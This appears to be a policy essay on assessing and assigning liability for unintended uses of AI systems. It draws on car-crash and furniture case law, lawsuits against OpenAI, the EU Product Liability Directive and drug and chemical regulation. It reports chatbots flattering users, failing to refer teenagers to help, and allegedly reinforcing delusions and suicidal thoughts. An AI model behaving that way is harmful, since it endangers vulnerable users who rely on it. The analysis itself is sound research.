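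An assessor does not have to test every use, though, if she can find the few that do most of the harm. Even a rough idea of where the danger lies helps her far more than trying to cover everything evenly. Suppose she can run 3,000 tests on the invented system with 100 million users, and each test simulates one user. If she divides the tests in proportion to use, the unplanned use gets 30, and she has about a 3% chance of seeing even one harm there. If she runs all 3,000 on it, her chance is 95%.

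Many uses also share the same faults. A model that flatters a user about her business plan will probably flatter another about his novel, so the results of a flattery test apply beyond the conversations tested. ISO's guidance applies a similar idea to systematic faults, such as software errors, whose probability is hard to estimate. It advises manufacturers to concentrate on preventing these faults instead of calculating the risk. The objection therefore rules out requiring developers to test everything, but it doesn't justify testing only the uses they planned.

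### What a stated purpose is good for

The best reason to keep intended use in risk assessment is that testers cannot judge whether a tool passes without knowing what it will be used for. A transcription tool that gets one word in 50 wrong may be good enough for the minutes of a club meeting but unacceptable for recording the dose of a medicine.

A stated purpose also helps settle who is responsible. Under ISO's standard, a company that changes a device's intended use and offers it under its own name counts as the manufacturer of the modified device. If Whisper had been a medical device, Nabla would have been responsible under this rule for assessing it for consultations. That seems right, because Nabla knew much more about consultations than OpenAI did. But the rule applies only when somebody offers the changed product to others, so it would not cover a person who asks a general chatbot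 about her own rash.

Bank supervisors rely on stated purposes too. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, lists "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use" first among the 16 components of its framework for examiners. The framework covers uses such as credit decisions and fraud detection. If an examiner finds a bank deciding loans with a system it had approved only for detecting fraud, she can object that this use falls outside the stated purpose. The OCC doesn't rely on purpose alone, since the framework also includes testing and performance monitoring.

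*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) uses predictive policing to show what can go wrong without a defined task. Researchers could build up evidence about predictive policing tools because each one did a single limited job. A police force that buys a general-purpose model doesn't have to define or measure the task before officers start using it, so checking its safety becomes optional. The paper concludes that better design cannot solve this problem, because it follows directly from how general, accessible and cheap these models are.

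That conclusion seems too pessimistic. A police force that wants a model to summarise witness statements can still write down that intended use and compare 200 summaries with the originals. A general-purpose model can produce summaries without either step, but a police chief or a regulator could require both.

Because manufacturers write their own statements of purpose, a company can describe a narrow purpose, do a small assessment, and still collect subscriptions from everyone who uses the product for something else. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* raises a related concern that the breadth of uses may let companies adapt their systems to work around regulations. A stated purpose is therefore useful for deciding who must test what, but it is a poor guide to which harms an assessor may ignore.

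### Starting from capabilities

An assessor can also begin with what a system enables people to do, regardless of what its developer intended. One measure is uplift, the difference the system makes to how well people perform a task. In a typical study, researchers give one group of novices the system and another group only ordinary resources such as a search engine, then compare the results. In November 2026 the US government invited public comment on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the agency now uses for AI.

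Capability tests make the most sense for rare uses that could do enormous damage. Nobody knows the chance that a user will try to make a biological weapon, but a developer can test whether its model would help. ISO's guidance similarly allows a manufacturer to judge a risk by its severity alone when nobody can estimate its probability.

A model's capabilities also depend on what other companies connect to it. The 2025 risk-management profile therefore recommends that developers consider the "reasonably foreseeable affordances" of products built on the model, such as access to tools. For example, a model that can send an email to ten thousand people is more dangerous than one that can only draft it.

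A risk assessment that starts from capabilities misses harm that requires very little ability. ELIZA could barely hold a conversation, yet people told it their secrets. The problem with Whisper was its errors, and COMPAS predicted reoffending about as well as untrained people did. A team that tested only for dangerous abilities would have found little to worry about in any of these systems.

### Starting from the people affected

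Another approach is to choose a group of people and test what happens when they use the system. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, did this with the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for teenagers on 18 August 2026. For the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, using the same ones before and after the launch.

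After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to help in more than one in four of the mental health conversations that called for it. It did refuse explicit sexual role-play. The testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but the parent accounts received no alerts. They received alerts only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

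OpenAI disputes the findings about alerts. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a spokesperson said that linking two accounts and activating the alerts can take several hours, so most of the tests may have finished before the alerts were working. Common Sense Media answered that it had linked some of the accounts for long enough, and that none of the test accounts had produced a timely alert. Even if OpenAI is right, the alerts would not have protected a teenager in danger during those first hours. The delay also doesn't explain the missed referrals, which don't depend on a parent's account.

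This approach estimates p well for people whom an average would hide. But the testers chose the prompts, so their results don't show how many teenagers have such conversations. It also depends on choosing the right groups. For example, any test of a coding assistant's users would miss Teresa's brother, whose messages she pasted into one.

Developers that build protections for a group also have to identify its members. The institute's testers registered some accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this, but over many days of testing the accounts never switched to the teenage version.

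### Starting from observed use

Once a system is in use, developers can replace some of their guesses about how people use it with records of actual use. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers on the same day as the institute's assessment. Teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

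These figures don't conflict with the institute's. The average includes teenagers who ask one question about homework, and a conversation about suicide can go badly in ten minutes. OpenAI also reported that nearly half of the teenagers who were reminded to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes. Some of them would have stopped anyway, so to measure the reminder's effect, the company would need to compare teenagers who got it with similar users who didn't.

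Usage data are the best source for n, but they have the gaps described earlier and come too late to help the first people harmed. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny team at OpenAI cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

The table gives a rough judgement of whether each starting point would have revealed four problems.

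| Problem | Intended use | Capabilities | People affected | Observed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper inventing sentences in medical notes | The fault, but not its effect on patients | No | Yes, with patients who pause often | No, because OpenAI could not see the use |
| GPT-4o flattering people who wanted advice | No | No | Probably | Yes, after release |
| COMPAS scores lengthening sentences | No | No | Yes | Not from the software's own records |
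| A user learning to poison a neighbour's bees | No | Yes, if testers ask about poisons | Only if testers think of neighbours | Probably not, because it is too rare |

No single method in the table catches all four, so a developer needs more than one. Before release, it can test for the most severe abilities whatever the product's purpose, and test ordinary advice with the people most likely to be hurt by a bad answer. After release, it can use the data to shift its tests towards the uses where n × p × s looks largest. In the invented example, that would mean spending most of the budget on 1% of the users. The developer of a downloadable model will never get most of that data, so it has to do more of its testing before release, when it can still decide not to publish the model.

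## How courts treat uses the maker did not intend

A court asks whether the maker should have taken into account a use that has already hurt someone, whereas a risk assessor has to guess which uses will matter before anyone is hurt. American courts developed much of their approach in car-crash lawsuits, and lawyers are now applying it to chatbots.

### Whether a car is made for crashing

Roy Evans was driving a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon across an intersection when another car hit its left side, which collapsed onto him and killed him. The station wagon had an X-shaped frame with no steel rails along its sides. His widow, Barbara, sued General Motors, arguing that side rails would have protected him better. She did not claim that the frame had caused the collision.

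In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held by two votes to one that a car's intended purpose does not include collisions, even if its maker can foresee them. It ruled for General Motors, which only had to make a car that was fit for driving and had no hidden defects. The majority accepted the company's argument that people are known to drive into lakes sometimes, but nobody suggests carmakers should therefore fit pontoons. The judges thought legislators should decide whether cars must be safe to crash in.

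Judge Kiley dissented. More than 45,000 people a year were dying in American traffic accidents, and he thought a carmaker owed its customers reasonable protection in foreseeable accidents that they could not avoid. He also noted that General Motors had advertised the side rails on another of its cars, the 1959 Oldsmobile, as added protection in side impacts.

Two years later another federal appeals court disagreed with the majority. Erling Larsen was driving a borrowed Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision pushed the steering shaft into his head. The shaft ran in one solid piece from just ahead of the front tyres to the driver, so it carried the force of the crash straight towards him. General Motors again argued that it did not make cars for collisions.

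In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), the Eighth Circuit accepted that a maker's duty depends on intended use, but called the company's reading of that phrase "much too narrow and unrealistic". Some people who drive on public roads will inevitably crash, and the court cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. A company that knows this cannot treat crashes as separate from the use it intends.

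The court also limited the duty. A carmaker need not build an accident-proof car "or even one that floats on water". It must take reasonable care, which means weighing the likelihood and gravity of an injury against the burden of preventing it. That does not require pontoons, which would burden every driver and help very few. The maker is also liable only for the extra injury its design causes. If a driver would have broken his arm in any car, but the steering shaft also fractured his skull, the maker is liable only for the skull fracture. The court kept the usual protection for makers when a use is both unintended and unforeseeable.

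In both cases federal judges were applying state law, so courts elsewhere could follow either ruling. Haase's *Automobile Crashworthiness* describes the resulting confusion, such as when a federal judge predicted in 1972 that Maryland would adopt the *Larsen* rule and a Maryland appeals court then rejected it. By 1977 most courts had chosen *Larsen*. That year the Seventh Circuit, which had decided *Evans*, heard *Huff v. White Motor Corp*, the case of a truck driver who died after his fuel tank ruptured and caught fire in a crash. The court found that its *Evans* rule was now in "a distinct minority" and abandoned it.

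*Larsen* deserved to prevail because makers decide what they intend. If intention alone set the limit of liability, a company could avoid responsibility for any accident by saying it had not intended it. The argument for leaving the matter to legislators had also weakened, because the car safety law Congress passed in 1966 expressly allowed people to keep suing companies that met the federal standards.

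### A chair used as a step

Larsen was using his car as its maker intended when he crashed, but Simone Phillips was standing on her kitchen chair to put a sugar bowl in a cupboard above her refrigerator. When she put her hand on the back of the chair to get down, the back came off, and she fell onto one of the metal uprights and was badly injured. The evidence suggested that the shop that assembled the chair had used screws that were too short. The shop argued that the chair was for sitting on and was no substitute for a stepladder.

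A jury awarded Phillips $25,000 and her husband $3,500. The California Court of Appeal upheld both awards in 1951 in *Phillips v. Ogle Aluminum Furniture*, holding that the jury was entitled to decide whether the shop should have expected someone to stand on the chair. During jury selection, the couple's lawyer had asked each juror whether they ever stood on a chair at home. Most said they did, though some had never stood on one of this type. The couple had also told the shop's decorator about the cupboard above the refrigerator, so the shop knew something about their kitchen as well as about people's general habits.

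Under California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when "used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way". The injured person must produce evidence of such a use. The maker can then try to prove misuse, but this defeats the claim completely only if an unforeseeable abuse or alteration of the product was the sole cause of the injury. If misuse was part of the cause, the jury can reduce the award. For example, someone who was 30% at fault for a $1 million injury would get $700,000.

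Popper and Adler argue in *The Misuse of Product Misuse* that a maker should not escape liability for a foreseeable use merely because it did not intend that use. California's instruction is largely consistent with this view, but the word "reasonably" gives the jury a lot of discretion. *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* (In Compliance Magazine) gives examples from a legal treatise. It was foreseeable that teenagers would scent a candle by pouring cologne on it, but not that somebody would hurl a beer bottle at a utility pole. Courts reached different conclusions about young people who rocked a vending machine until it fell on them. One court explained that foreseeability does not include "the far reaches of pessimistic imagination". This is a sensible limit, but it would not help a designer predict how a court would rule on the vending machine.

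### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They claim strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI attributed any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse", "unintended use" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. It cited its ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm and its terms of use, which required under-18s to have a parent's permission and prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards. It also argued that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

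The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had designed it to work. The family alleges that OpenAI rushed the release of GPT-4o and relaxed its rules so that the model would keep talking to people about suicide. It also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet nobody intervened. No jury has heard either side's evidence.

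OpenAI's pleading combines the questions of whether it intended this use, whether it permitted it and whether it could have foreseen it, which have different answers. OpenAI certainly did not intend this use, and its rules did not permit it. But a company that bans a use has evidently thought of it, and OpenAI's standard safety tests already covered suicide. It will therefore have trouble showing that such conversations were unforeseeable. Defendants often plead every defence they might need, so OpenAI may not expect to rely on this one.

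In *Larsen*, the Eighth Circuit considered collisions foreseeable "with or without fault of the user", and drivers who cause them have often broken a traffic law. By the same reasoning, a user's breach of an AI system's terms of use would not excuse a defective design, though a jury might reduce the damages because of the breach.

The terms might still count as a warning. According to In Compliance Magazine, once a maker has made its product as safe as it can, it can generally rely on an adequate warning, even if it knows some people will ignore it. But a clause in a long document that few teenagers read is a poor warning. A message during the conversation that directs someone to a crisis line is much better, so the 100 messages probably help OpenAI more than its terms do.

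OpenAI has a better argument on causation. The family has to prove that ChatGPT's design was a substantial factor in Adam's death, and OpenAI can cite his earlier difficulties. It can also argue that stricter safeguards could harm users, because a chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide would abandon people who came to it for help. The family can answer that OpenAI had other choices, such as alerting a parent, which ChatGPT can now do for linked accounts.

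Courts must also decide whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with her suit against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, over the death of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed this distinction.

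Raine's case is now part of the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits and paused them until a trial judge could take over. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 coordinated suits by 1 December. The court does not seem to have ruled yet on the misuse defence.

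One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*) that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Discussing Greek philosophy with a chatbot isn't misuse. If the father's account is right, the court would have to decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen that an ordinary conversation could become dangerous, much as the judges in *Larsen* considered the dangers of ordinary driving.

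OpenAI also faces claims from governments. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against the company in October 2026.

### When the user harms someone else

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A woman later sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

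OpenAI may be right that it could not have known this man's plans, but it could foresee that some users would plan violence, since it forbids them to use ChatGPT for that. The case may depend on what he typed and whether the company's software detected it. Even then, courts hesitate to hold a seller liable for a customer's crime. California's rules would not govern a Florida case, but they show what a defendant may have to prove. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the other person's conduct must have been a highly unusual or extraordinary response to the situation, and the defendant must have had no reason to expect it.

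Two cases about speeding show how the law has changed. In the Seventh Circuit's *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967), a man injured by a speeding driver blamed the carmaker for selling a car that could go so fast. The court applied *Evans* and rejected his claim. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), the Supreme Court of Georgia considered a photo filter that displayed the user's speed. A driver had allegedly been using it at over 100 miles an hour when she hit another car. The court did not decide whether Snapchat was to blame, but it let the injured couple's suit continue, holding that a designer's duty to reduce foreseeable risks can extend to deliberate misuse by someone else.

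A filter that displays speed gives people a reason to drive fast, whereas a powerful engine only makes it possible. The Florida plaintiff would have a stronger case if she could show that ChatGPT's design encouraged violence than if it only supplied facts the gunman could have found in a library.

It is harder for a company to claim it did not know about a danger after someone has reported it. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation, while her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. If the lawyer is right, OpenAI did not have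 to predict the danger, because someone had already reported it.

OpenAI also failed to halt a federal suit about a man named Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. The suit alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. The ruling, reported in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, apparently concerned whether to pause the case while a similar one went through state courts. It is therefore not evidence that judges consider such a killing foreseeable.

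### Whether usage data make a use foreseeable

A company can learn of a misuse after it has sold the product. In Compliance Magazine explains that one incident may not be enough to require action, but each further incident makes it easier to argue that the misuse has become foreseeable. The company can then be liable for failing to warn customers or recall the product, even if the product was sound when sold.

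Usage data could provide this kind of evidence on a very large scale. After OpenAI published its estimate in October 2025 of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, it could hardly call such conversations unforeseeable. But the estimate came six months after Adam Raine's death, so his family would need earlier records to prove what OpenAI should have known while he was using ChatGPT. They could also cite public statements, such as the company's admission in May 2025 that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

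A single record should not be enough to make a use foreseeable. If a billion people use a chatbot each week, a use that only one in ten million tries still has 100 users. If one record were enough, almost every use would be foreseeable, and the limit in *Larsen* would have almost no effect. A record on a server also doesn't prove that the developer knew about the use, because nobody may have read it. Courts can deal with part of this problem by weighing the risk against the burden of precautions, since a developer would have to do little to prevent a rare and mild harm, even a foreseeable one.

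The rule may also discourage developers from studying how people use their systems. The trade magazine *In Compliance* warns manufacturers that an injured person's lawyer could present a hazard listed in a risk assessment as an admission that the company foresaw it. A warning issued after the sale could be used the same way. A lawyer at an AI company could reasonably give similar advice about a study of users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. If the study finds harm, the company has to fix the problem quickly or explain to a jury why it didn't. A competitor that never did such a study can claim it didn't know about the harm. Discouraging these studies matters most for rare uses, which outsiders are unlikely to discover.

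However, ignorance is a poor defence when the test is what a company should have foreseen. The Eighth Circuit held in *Larsen* that makers have a duty to inspect and test their designs. An AI developer that did not monitor use could still lose if the use had appeared in news reports, surveys or public chat logs, and a court could order it to hand over its own records. Monitoring can also help a defendant. *In Compliance Magazine* says a long period without a particular misuse is probably the best evidence that the misuse is not foreseeable, and only a company that has monitored use can offer such evidence. The magazine therefore recommends monitoring despite the legal risk.

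OpenAI published its suicide estimate two months after the Raines sued, so the threat of liability does not always stop a company from publishing. But outsiders can't know how many studies lawyers have stopped. The rule probably discourages developers from recording and publishing results more than it discourages them from studying how people use their systems, because they need usage data to run their business. Other developers still lose the chance to learn from unpublished results.

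Lawmakers could protect safety research without protecting the company from claims. To avoid discouraging repairs, US federal courts generally do not let an injured person use a later repair to prove that a product was defective. California's version of this rule does not apply to strict liability. Such rules also usually protect only the repair, not the study that led to it. US drug regulators offer a narrower protection: a firm's knowledge of an unapproved use does not by itself prove that the firm intended that use.

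Congress gave hospitals more protection in 2005. The safety analyses they prepare for designated organisations mostly cannot be used in lawsuits, but patients can still use their own medical records. A similar law for AI could protect a developer's study of emotional dependence while letting a bereaved family obtain the chat logs. It would need firm limits to stop companies from labelling embarrassing documents as safety analyses.

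### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and explicitly covers software, including AI systems, though not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health.

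Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use", along with its design, its instructions and the needs of its intended users. Under the 1985 law, courts also had to consider how people could reasonably be expected to use a product. According to the new directive's introductory text, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, which would almost certainly cover standing on a kitchen chair. The text's own examples are a machine operator's lapse of concentration and the predictable behaviour of children.

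Under the directive, courts judge a product's safety as of the time it left the manufacturer's control. A chair leaves that control when it is sold, but a company that runs and updates a chatbot on its own servers keeps control of it, so uses that appear after the launch should count in judging its safety. The company also cannot use its terms to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person, although that person's own fault can reduce or eliminate the compensation.

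The directive also gives developers a reason to hand over the usage records they have. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to prove otherwise. But this does not require developers to study how people use their systems.

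It is less clear whether the directive covers bad advice, because its introductory text states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. It held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could argue that a chatbot's answer about a rash is no different. A claimant could reply that a newspaper prints the same words for everyone, while a chatbot's design determines how it responds to each user, including whether it flatters someone who needs a doctor.

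## How drug and chemical rules handle new uses

Drug and chemical regulators have spent decades deciding how to handle new uses of products already on sale. American law lets doctors try an approved drug for a new purpose immediately, but for some chemicals it makes companies wait until the government has reviewed the new use. EU law lets a business that buys a chemical ask its supplier to check whether a new use is safe.

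### Off-label prescribing

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective for its intended uses. The FDA approves the drug only for those uses, which the label lists. Doctors may still prescribe it for other uses if they judge this medically appropriate, which is called off-label use. The FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* gives examples such as using a chemotherapy drug to treat a different cancer, or telling a patient to take two tablets a day instead of one. The FDA has not determined that the drug is safe and effective for such uses.

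*Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making* quotes the US Supreme Court's view that off-label prescribing is a "necessary corollary" of regulating drugs without interfering in the practice of medicine. Off-label prescribing also gives doctors an option when no drug is approved for an illness or the patient has tried all the approved ones. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) points out that drug trials have historically excluded children and pregnant women, so doctors treating them often have to go beyond the label.

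*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) examined how American doctors prescribed 160 common drugs in 2001. About 21% of the use was off-label, and 73% of that (roughly 15% of all use) had little or no scientific support. For gabapentin, an anticonvulsant, the off-label share was 83%.

More recently, Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, analysed 1.6 million American prescriptions from 2016 to 2021. They classed 25% as off-label because the patient had no condition the drug was approved for. The share was about 44% under a stricter test, which requires the drug to be approved for the condition it was prescribed for. An antidepressant prescribed to help a woman with depression sleep is off-label only under the stricter test. Blankart and Lichtenberg did not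 grade the evidence for each use, so their study doesn't update the earlier 73% figure.

Keeping to the label does not guarantee safety either. In the same data, 56% of on-label prescriptions went to patients with another condition for which the label advises against the drug, compared with 49% of off-label ones. The quality of the evidence may matter more than the label. Eguale and colleagues followed patients in Quebec and reported in 2016 that harmful side effects were about one and a half times as common with off-label uses that lacked strong evidence as with approved uses. Off-label uses with strong evidence carried about the same risk as approved ones.

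### Why nobody tests the new use

Trazodone shows how a drug use can become popular without a proper test. The FDA approved it for depression in 1981. Kadiyala and colleagues estimate that Americans filled about 24 million prescriptions for it in 2019. At least 85% were off-label, mostly for insomnia. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises doctors not to use it for insomnia, but two reviews of the research concluded that it works.

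A large trial could settle the matter. Americans spent about $195 million on trazodone for insomnia in 2019, and a trial for FDA approval typically costs about $19 million. But the manufacturers have little reason to pay for one. They would lose most of their sales if it failed, and competitors could sell more too if it succeeded, because trazodone is generic.

Untested uses can do harm for years before anyone notices. Kadiyala and colleagues give the example of hormone replacement therapy, which was approved for symptoms of menopause. Doctors also prescribed it to prevent heart disease because observational studies looked promising. A randomised trial then found that the therapy increased heart disease and breast cancer.

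The FDA is trying to fill some of these gaps. In *Drug Repurposing for Unmet Medical Needs* (2026), the agency asked the public to suggest new uses for approved drugs where no company seems interested in seeking approval for the new use. It had recently approved one such use, leucovorin for a rare genetic disorder, after a systematic review of published studies and case reports. The agency also asked how it could collect data on unapproved uses, which suggests that it lacks good data on them now.

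### How the FDA decides what a company intends

Doctors may prescribe a drug off-label, meaning for a use the FDA hasn't approved, but a company may not market it for that use. The FDA therefore has to determine what use a company intends, and it does not simply accept the company's own account. Under its regulation, as amended (Federal Register, 2021), the agency looks for "objective intent" in the company's statements, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances of its sale. *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021) sets out a nearly identical rule for medical devices.

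The FDA's explanation of the rule describes people who sold balloons of laughing gas in the car park of a rock concert. They didn't need a label or an advertisement, because buyers could tell from the setting what the gas was for. A shop in Minnesota sold synthetic marijuana as incense marked "not for human consumption", but a jury still convicted the sellers. The FDA can also use a product's design as evidence of intent, such as when a company sells a stent for one part of the body but makes it in a size that fits another.

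A company's knowledge of its customers is harder to interpret. According to FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*, the old regulation required a manufacturer that knew of another use to provide adequate labelling for it. Read literally, this could have applied to a company that had only read about the use in a medical journal. The FDA proposed deleting this requirement in 2015 and did so in 2021. The regulation now states that the FDA will not regard a company as intending an unapproved use "based solely on" the company's knowledge that healthcare providers prescribe the drug that way.

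One commenter asked the FDA to remove the word "solely" because it implies that a company's knowledge of off-label use can still count alongside other evidence. The FDA kept the word for that reason. Cusker Gonzalez and Agostinelli (2022), in *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions*, argue that companies should be free to meet the demand for off-label use. This matters in practice because a company deciding how much trazodone to make has to count the people who take it for sleep.

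If a company sends doctors specific safety warnings to reduce the risk of an unapproved use, the FDA does not treat the warnings as evidence that the company intends that use. Otherwise, a company that learned of a dangerous unapproved use would have a reason not to warn doctors.

The protection for knowledge covers only products already lawfully on the market for at least one medical use. The people selling laughing gas could not rely on it, so the government could use their knowledge of what customers did with the balloons against them.

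### Significant new uses of chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the main American law on industrial chemicals, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider the circumstances in which a chemical is "intended, known, or reasonably foreseen" to be made, used or thrown away, according to the U.S. Code. The EPA decides what these circumstances are, so a manufacturer can't limit the review by describing its product narrowly. Because "known" uses are included, the agency also doesn't have to show that a use already happening was foreseeable. However, the EPA has generally left out deliberate misuse, such as inhaling a solvent to get high.

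Suppose a company invents a solvent for cleaning metal parts in sealed machines. The company has to notify the EPA before manufacturing it. The agency decides that the solvent is acceptable in a sealed machine but might be dangerous to breathe, and orders the company to sell it only for that purpose. EPA's *Actions under TSCA Section 5* explains that such an order binds only the company that submitted the notice. Another company could therefore make the same solvent and put it in a carpet spray.

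To prevent this, the EPA usually follows the order with a significant new use rule, which applies to every manufacturer and processor. Before the agency designates a use as significant and new, the U.S. Code requires it to consider factors such as the chemical's expected production volume and whether the use would increase the "magnitude and duration" of exposure. A carpet spray would be an obvious candidate because it would expose families, including toddlers who crawl on the carpet.

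The company that wants to make the spray then has to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts, according to EPA's *Filing a Significant New Use Notice (SNUN) under TSCA*. The agency must review the risk without considering costs, and must consider groups who are especially exposed or susceptible. If it finds that the spray is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead. EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances* (2023) says that if the agency finds an unreasonable risk, or lacks the information to judge, it must impose protections before production for that use can proceed.

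EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances* (2025) designates as new any activity that departs from the restrictions in the original orders, so the agency does not have to list every use that concerns it. Like a safety specification that lists the allowed uses, the rule covers a use such as a carpet spray even if nobody at the EPA thought of it.

But the system covers only chemicals for which the EPA has written such a rule, and the agency does not treat a use as new if companies were already engaged in it when the agency proposed the rule. The EPA proposed the 2025 rules in December 2024 and published the final version the following June.

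A supplier's knowledge of a customer's new use has a very different effect under the EPA's general rules than under the FDA's regulation. If a supplier learns that a customer has started a significant new use of a chemical without notifying the EPA, the supplier must stop supplying the chemical and file a notice itself. The supplier can avoid this by informing the customer and the EPA within 15 working days and getting the customer's written assurance that it will not use the chemical that way.

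### REACH and the buyer's use

The EU's main chemicals regulation, REACH, dates from 2006 and relies less on the regulator and more on businesses sharing information with each other. A company that makes or imports at least ten tonnes of a substance a year generally has to assess its safety. If the substance is hazardous, the assessment must cover its "identified uses", which include uses the company intends and uses its direct customers have told it about in writing. The company then sends its customers the conditions for safe use along with a safety data sheet.

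A furniture maker in Europe might buy the same solvent to strip varnish by hand, even though the supplier's instructions cover only sealed machines. Article 37 lets the furniture maker tell the supplier about this use in writing. The supplier must then assess the use before its next delivery or within a month, whichever is later. If it concludes that it can't support the use because of the danger to health or the environment, it must give the furniture maker and the European Chemicals Agency its reasons in writing.

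The furniture maker may not want to reveal a new process to a supplier that also sells to its competitors. It can instead do its own assessment of the use, follow the conditions the supplier has already set, or buy from a supplier whose assessment covers varnish. If it does its own assessment, it must report the use to the agency but doesn't need permission. It has up to 12 months to finish the assessment after receiving a data sheet with the substance's registration number.

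A business that uses less than a tonne of the substance a year can skip the full assessment, though it still has to identify and take suitable precautions. But companies generally need the European Commission's permission for each use of a substance on REACH's authorisation list, which includes some substances that cause cancer.

This arrangement is useful because it combines the supplier's knowledge of the chemical with the buyer's knowledge of the workshop, which both of them need. However, a buyer who never reads the data sheet, or prefers not to ask, may go ahead with a new use without anyone noticing.

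| System | Who has to notice the new use? | Who assesses it? | Does the user have to wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-label drugs, US | The prescribing doctor | The doctor, for each patient | No, but the company can't market the use without approval |
| Significant new uses of chemicals, US | The company planning to make or process the chemical for that use | The EPA | Yes, at least 90 days |
| Chemicals under REACH, EU | The business using the chemical | Its supplier, or the business itself | Usually not for permission |

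The American drug system gets new treatments to patients quickly, but often without good evidence. The EPA's review protects better against untested uses but delays harmless ones. REACH calls for an assessment but usually doesn't require approval, which is a reasonable compromise when the businesses are competent and honest.

### Whether AI could have an FDA

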